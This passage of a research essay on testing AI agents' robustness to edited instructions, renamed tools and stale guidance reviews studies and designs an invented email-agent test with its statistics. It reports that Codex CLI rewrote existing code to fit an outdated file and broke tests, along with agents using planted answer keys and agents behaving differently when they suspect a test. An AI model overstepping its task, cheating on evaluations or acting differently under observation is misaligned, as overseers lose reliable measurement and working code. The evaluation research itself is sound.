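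Many of the edits change information as well as wording, so these losses alone are not evidence of literal anchoring. Writing `search-code` for a tool called `search_code` changes only the spelling, but deleting a figure from the notes removes information, and an agent that understands the goal perfectly may still fail. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging edit. The agent could sometimes recover by asking a simulated user, so a failure there may show only that it did not ask.

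A language model also checked that each edit preserved the goal, but this check may sometimes have failed. One published example changes the target branch in the user's request from "main" to "release". Unless something else in the task reveals the right branch, this edit changes the goal, and an agent that follows it is doing what the user asked.

False tool descriptions seem to be especially harmful. When Xu and colleagues altered the tools given to one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for adding a nonexistent tool and 5.3 for removing a real one. In one case, the new description falsely claimed that a tool could read only certain types of file. A plausible explanation for the larger drop is that the agent can still call a misdescribed tool and gets no error message, so nothing prompts it to check. But the comparison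 is small. The drops correspond to a net loss of four tasks out of 19 for rewritten descriptions, one out of 23 for added tools and one out of 19 for removed tools.

### Thirty failures

Xu and colleagues also read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It never suggested that anyone had altered its instructions, notes or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a wrong value and using it in later steps.

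One of these runs concerned the value that a company would gain by buying another. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times the earnings of the other company, which earned $466 million. The correct answer was

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

or about $5.9 billion. The experimenters deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes but left it in two places in a slide deck that the agent could open. The request also told the agent to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which was a hint that it needed them. The agent dismissed this as irrelevant, searched the deck only for the earnings, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097. That is the price of the purchase, not the gain.

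The audit cannot show how much noticing a problem helps, because it includes only failures. Measuring that would require counting how often the agent voiced doubts in altered runs that succeeded. The audit also explains little of the model's large drop on APEX-Agents, since only ten of the 30 failures come from that benchmark. A fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 runs equals losing full marks on about 123 of them. Most of the loss must come from partly correct work or from other runs outside the audit.

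### Noticing a conflict and following the guidance anyway

An agent can also notice that its guidance is out of date and still follow it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, wrote 40 small software projects with instruction files that contradicted the code. A file might specify `print` for messages, for instance, when all the existing code used a logging tool. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project and followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

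When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own settings that gave existing code priority, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents could therefore detect the conflict and follow the code. Without that sentence, they had apparently given the instruction file more authority, perhaps because developers train models to rank instructions above text they find while working. This ranking protects an agent from malicious text on a web page, but it also leads the agent to follow outdated instructions that the code contradicts.

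Following the file in such cases is not clearly a mistake. A team may have written the new rule to move away from the old code, in which case an agent that complies and reports the mismatch has served the team well. Codex CLI's behavior is harder to defend, because in 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

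The closed road differs because it physically stops the agent. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in three real software projects, whose instruction files named folders that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed the bug in nearly all of the 732 runs, whether the researchers left the outdated line in place, corrected it or removed it. In the project where the line gave a command for running tests, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. Across the projects, agents found the right location in 130 of the 133 runs in which they had used an old path.

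The success rate did not reflect some wasted work and one risk. With the outdated test command, Sonnet needed about two more tool calls per run than with the correct one. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check after the repair ran no tests, although the computer reported that the command had succeeded. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would meet the same problem.

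Coding agents in late 2026 often recover when outdated guidance leads to a visible failure. Visible failure is not always enough, since the web agents kept repeating single clicks after the click rules had changed. Agents more easily disregard evidence that does not block them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in 68 (72%) of the runs it examined that went wrong, the agent had received evidence against its error before the consequences appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19.

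### Solutions that agents saw and did not use

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents respond to unexpected useful information by placing a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and calendars, the help page listed a command with the explanation that it "returns the complete solution to this task". In two other benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder.

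The table gives ranges across three models, as percentages of runs. An agent saw the solution if the help text or the file's name appeared in what it read, and used the solution if it opened the file or called the command.

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98 | 6–17 |
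| AppWorld (everyday apps) | over 90 | under 7 |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate relevant surprises. But an agent may be right not to use a ready-made answer. *CheatBench* (2026) counts reading a planted answer key as cheating when the user clearly expects honest work. Engländer and colleagues' prompts also told agents to complete the task "all by yourself". In context, this meant not asking the user for help, but a model could take it as a reason to avoid someone else's solution.

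To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model read what agents wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution but did not use it. The model found no case of an agent suspecting a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. Most often, they did not mention the solution. This favours the curiosity explanation, although an agent that has learned to avoid answer keys might do so without writing down why.

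Renaming the solution file is a better test of whether the agent was avoiding answers, because such an agent should open a file with an innocent-looking name more often. In Terminal-Bench runs, gpt-oss-120b opened the file 37.1% of the time when it was called "solution.sh" and 37.5% of the time when the researchers called it README.md, an ordinary name for a file of instructions.

The Terminal-Bench prompt also told agents to investigate every file they discovered. An agent that saw the solution file but didn't open it was disobeying that instruction, so its behaviour is hard to call proper restraint. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect when it first saw the file raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%, which also suggests that it had often missed that the file was relevant.

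The AppWorld result is harder to interpret. The prompt required agents to read the help page but did not require them to try every command, and the listed command openly offered the answer. Agents rarely commented on the command, so inattention probably explains many of the runs. Even if it explains all of them, a developer might not want to train agents to use such commands more often, because the same habit could lead them to use answer keys that they should leave alone.

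A test of curiosity would be easier to interpret if agents were clearly allowed to use the information. In MIRAGE, they are allowed to use the recipe command, because looking up a valid recipe is part of playing the game. GPT-4.1-mini still won only 12% of games when its guidance contained an invalid recipe, so reluctance to cheat cannot be the only reason that agents fail to use information available in their environment.

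## Designing a test and ruling out other explanations

An agent that ignores a useful command may be inattentive, reluctant to cheat or unsure what the command does. Experimenters often think of these explanations only after they have the results, when it is too late to add a comparison that would tell them apart. The test below is designed from the start to distinguish between them. The test and all its results are invented.

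### One hundred tasks in four versions

A company has trained an agent on recorded runs in an email program. The program has a tool called `archive`, which moves a message to the archive, and one called `forward`, which sends it to a colleague. The agent reads a description of each tool at the start of every task. In each of the 100 tasks, its instruction is to archive a particular message, such as the latest invoice from a printer company. A run succeeds if that message is in the archive at the end and the agent has not sent it to anyone.

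The experimenter runs every task in four versions. The tools' names differ between versions, but the descriptions of what each tool does are always accurate. The base model is the same language model before its training on email.

| Version (invented) | Tool that archives | Tool that sends | Trained agent: successes | Base model: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `archive` | `forward` | 80 | 50 |
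| Renamed | `store` | `relay` | 62 | 45 |
| Scrambled | `zib` | `dov` | 58 | 44 |
| Swapped | `forward` | `archive` | 25 | 40 |

Renaming costs the trained agent 18 successes, which is a drop of 18 percentage points, or 22.5% in relative terms. Another hundred tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate how different. If a share *p* of *n* tasks succeeds, its standard error is

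SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

which gives 4.0 points for the original version and 4.9 for the renamed one. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.3 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 18, or roughly 6 to 30 points.

The runs are probably not independent, because both versions use the same tasks, and a message that is hard to find under one set of names is hard to find under the other. A paired comparison uses this by counting how many tasks the agent lost and how many it gained. Suppose it lost 20 tasks and gained 2. With *b* tasks lost and *c* gained, the standard error of the drop is

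SE = (1/*n*) √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* )

or 4.3 points, and the interval narrows to between 9.5 and 26.5. If the agent had instead lost 30 tasks and gained 12, the drop would still be 18 points, but the interval would be as wide as before. Pairing helps only to the extent that the agent succeeds on the same tasks in both versions.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the difference between them is significant. It calculates (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The result is 14.7 for 20 tasks lost and 2 gained, and 7.7 for 30 lost and 12 gained. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to agents that operate a desktop computer, counting a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. After cosmetic changes to the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had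 a significant net loss of 20 tasks, while GPT-5's net loss of 10 was not significant.

### The excess drop

Renaming may have made the tasks harder for any model. The base model's drop from 50 to 45 gives an estimate of this effect, since that model had not learned the email program's names. If renaming lowers every model's score by 5 points, the trained agent's *excess drop*, the part associated with its training, is 18 − 5 = 13 points.

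The excess drop is less certain than either of the drops it comes from. If all four sets of runs are independent, its interval is about −6 to 32 points, so the training might have made no difference. If the runs are instead paired, with 20 lost and 2 gained for the trained agent and 9 lost and 4 gained for the base model, the interval is about 2 to 24 points, which excludes zero. Readers can't calculate this narrower interval from the four totals alone, so publishing only the totals would leave out the evidence for the main conclusion.

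The 13-point figure also assumes that "equally hard" means renaming lowers every model's score by the same number of points. The base model lost a tenth of its successes. If renaming instead lowers every model's score by that proportion, the trained agent would have fallen to 72 from renaming alone, and the excess drop would be 10 points.

A hundred tasks are also too few to measure the base model's own drop. An experimenter would need about 400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points, if about 13% of tasks change outcome between versions.

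### Passing every variant

An experimenter may also write four paraphrases of each request. Suppose the agent passes 80% of the tasks with each paraphrase. If its failures are independent, it passes all four versions of 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of tasks. If it always fails on the same tasks, it passes all four versions of 80%, and if every failure falls on a different task, 20%. The average is 80% in all three cases, so an experimenter needs a score for whole groups, like contrast consistency, to tell them apart.

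Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual questions and maths problems for 13 models. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored only 1.5 points higher when they used its most common answer across the wordings instead of its answer to the original, even though the two answers differed on 12.7% of the problems.

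An agent can have a low score for passing every variant of a task even if the wording has no effect. With an 80% chance of passing a task on each independent run, it would pass four identical copies only 41% of the time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 unedited issues. One agent resolved 34.4% of the issues in an average run, but it would resolve only an estimated 15.5% in all five of five runs. A test with four paraphrases therefore needs to compare the score for passing all four with the score for passing four runs of the original.

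Testing four paraphrases of each of 100 tasks gives 400 runs, but the results are not independent. If the agent treats all four wordings of a task alike, the standard error is still 4 points, while a formula that assumed 400 separate tasks would give 2. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test about a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases.

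### What the swapped tools show

The swapped version is a cue-conflict test. Its 25 successes do not show what happened in the other 75 runs, so the experimenter sorts all 100 runs by which of the two tools the agent used first on the right message.

| Outcome with swapped names (invented) | Trained agent | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the goal: used `forward`, which archives | 25 | 40 |
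| Followed the word: used `archive`, which sends | 55 | 8 |
| Neither | 20 | 52 |

An agent confused by the conflict might choose between the tools at random. If the trained agent had done so in the 80 runs where it used one of them, it would have picked `archive` about 40 times, and usually between 31 and 49. It picked `archive` 55 times, which is too many for random choice. The base model rarely picked it, so the training seems to have made the agent rely on the word. Interface Reliance counts an agent's choices when both names work, so it can detect a preference for a word. The swap tests whether the agent acts on the word even when doing so defeats the user's purpose.

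Publishing only the share of choices that followed the word (55/80, or 69%) would be a mistake. An agent that followed the word 11 times, the goal 5 times and neither 84 times would have the same share, although it hardly ever used either tool on the right message. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise a well-known test of image classifiers for this reason. The test shows pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, and a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same rating as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In many of the pictures, one cue was also much harder to recognise than the other. The email test would have this second defect if the tool names were prominent and the descriptions were buried in a long manual.

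None of the four versions changes what the user wants, so an agent that ignores the user's verb and always archives the right message could still score well. The experimenter therefore adds a version that keeps the original tool names but asks the agent to forward each message instead of archiving it. If the trained agent forwards the message in 74 runs and archives it in 3, it is using the verb, and literal anchoring reasonably describes its failures under the new names. If it archives the message in 70 runs, the right description is instruction neglect.

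### Rival explanations and their controls

**The edit made the task harder.** Besides running the base model, an experimenter can check whether the agent has understood the change. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) does this for base-9 arithmetic by asking which number follows a given one. A model that is still counting in base 10 will get some of these wrong. In the email test, the experimenter can ask the agent which tool archives a message. If it names the right tool and then uses the other one, misreading the description does not explain its choice.

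**The paraphrase may have changed the meaning.** People who don't know which verdict would help the study should check the edits. Kim and colleagues did this with their household instructions, although their three annotators were volunteers from their own research group. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs, and they agreed that 92 to 98% of the paraphrases asked for exactly the same thing as the originals. If the edits had changed the meaning of 8 of the 100 email tasks, those 8 tasks could explain at most 8 of the 18 lost points.

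A language model can check more pairs than people can, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both writing and checking, and added a second filter of a different kind. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses two different models and gives the checking model only the original instruction and the candidate. Checks can still miss small changes in meaning. *AgentRobustBench* mentions "standard deviation" reworded as "variance measure" as a risky edit, yet its automatic judge found no shift of intent in any of the parameter descriptions it checked. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that took the rewording literally could enter the wrong number.

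Some edits make the correct response unclear. Ismailov and Asanova took a problem about counting runs of "non-space characters" and replaced "characters" with terms such as "phonemes". The models kept splitting the text at spaces. This is wrong if the user meant units of sound but reasonable if the user misused a technical term, so an experimenter should leave such items out. The original request can also be unclear. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote desktop tasks to spell out what the checker required, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%.

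**The model does not know the new word.** The household study checked for this by asking models to match each synonym to a label. But a model may know a rare word and still do worse with it. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (*Adam's Law*, 2026) rewrote school maths problems in common and in rare words, and kept only versions that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. Three models scored about 8 points lower with the rare words. The rare versions were also harder to read by a standard formula (about grade 6 instead of grade 4), so rarity may not be the whole cause. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), every base model tested gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. New names should therefore be about as common as the old ones.

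**The strings split into odd tokens.** A meaningless name may break into more tokens than a familiar one, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) finds that splitting the same text more finely generally lowers performance. Even a change of style can alter the split. In *TokDrift* (2025), Llama 3 splits `_sortedLst` into three tokens and its rewritten form into two. The experimenter can choose names with equal numbers of tokens, or compare tasks where the split changed with tasks where it didn't.

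Swapping familiar names avoids the extra tokens that unfamiliar ones can add. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules of a small programming language in which "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. In another version, they replaced the usual symbols with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script. The median human-written program took up 142 tokens in the rare script but 81 in both the normal and swapped versions, so extra tokens can't explain a model's failure on the swapped version.

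**The run was unlucky.** In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with nothing edited. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. It also changed what they were measuring, since one agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Repeating each task is a better remedy, but its benefit is limited. In an example by Miller with tasks of evenly spread difficulty, running each task twice reduces the variance of the score by a third and running it four times reduces it by half, but further runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, adding new tasks reduces the variance more than repeating the same ones.

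**The agent noticed the test.** A tool called `zib` looks artificial, and an agent that suspects a test may behave unusually. Some coding agents undid the rewriting they found, and a planner recognised several disguised puzzles. Experimenters can search the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) did this for 1,680 runs, and most matches for words like "evaluator" were ordinary parts of the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) has a language model grade each record on a scale that starts at no sign of awareness. Remarks about being in a simulated environment count as a sign, but the word "test" or "evaluate" alone does not always count. Neither method detects a suspicion that the agent never writes down. Experimenters can also give a strange name only to a tool that the task does not need. If the score still falls, the strangeness of the name is the cause.

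### Is a paraphrase harmless?

Edits also differ in size. A paraphrase may rewrite half of a request while a formatting change moves a few line breaks, so the paraphrase could have more effect only because it changes more text. Zhang and Guo controlled for size in *AgentDiff*, their May 2026 comparison of rewording with presentation changes. They divided the comparison into 68 cells, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a scaffold. Within each cell, they sorted the edited questions into ten groups by the share of characters changed, and kept equal numbers of rewordings and presentation changes from each group.

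For each kind of edit, the researchers counted how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. The gap in this rate between rewording and changes of presentation was 18.90 percentage points before they matched the edits by size and 19.69 points after, so the size of the edits does not explain it.

The direction of the result is better supported than its size. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells, but it averaged 11.10 points in the 48 cells without Qwen models and, by implication, about 40 points in the other 20. A small Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases and synonyms. On an eleventh model that Zhang and Guo had kept out of the analysis, the gap was only 1.08 points in the cells where they expected a gap. When a second language model rechecked a sample of the judgements, agreement with the first was only moderate, and the gap was positive in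 20 of 36 cells.

Zhang and Guo call paraphrases and synonyms "meaning-bearing" because these edits change the words that carry the content. The label doesn't mean that the goal changes, since all five of their edits are supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), however, classes synonyms as meaning-preserving, and *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrase as a placebo.

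They wanted a placebo because any edit may change a model's answer. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. They also matched the size of the edits, because paraphrases that changed more words altered more answers. To check that the method could detect a real effect, they swapped the gender and asked a model whether the patient was male. It changed its answer in 87% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase.

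A paraphrase of similar size is a suitable placebo when testing whether an agent responds to a changed goal, such as "forward" in place of "archive", because it shows how much the agent's behaviour changes when only the wording does. It is unsuitable when testing whether the agent depends on particular words, since the comparison would subtract the effect under study. The household agents failed mainly on synonyms, so a baseline of synonyms would have hidden the fault. A change of formatting, or a new name for an unused tool, is a better placebo for this second test.

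### What to report

- What counts as success in each version, and who checked that the edits kept or changed the goal.
- Every old and new name, with its description, how common it is and how many tokens it takes up.
- The original and edited scores, with the drop in percentage points and in relative terms.
- The numbers of tasks and of runs per task, the tasks lost and gained, and an interval that keeps all variants of a task together.
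- The base model's results on the same edits, and the excess drop.
- For swapped names, separate counts for the word, the goal and neither.
- At least one goal-changing edit, scored against both the new goal and the old one.
- The share of tasks passed in every variant, the number of variants, and the share passed in as many runs of the original.
- How often the agent used an old name, undid the edit, recognised the original task or mentioned a test.
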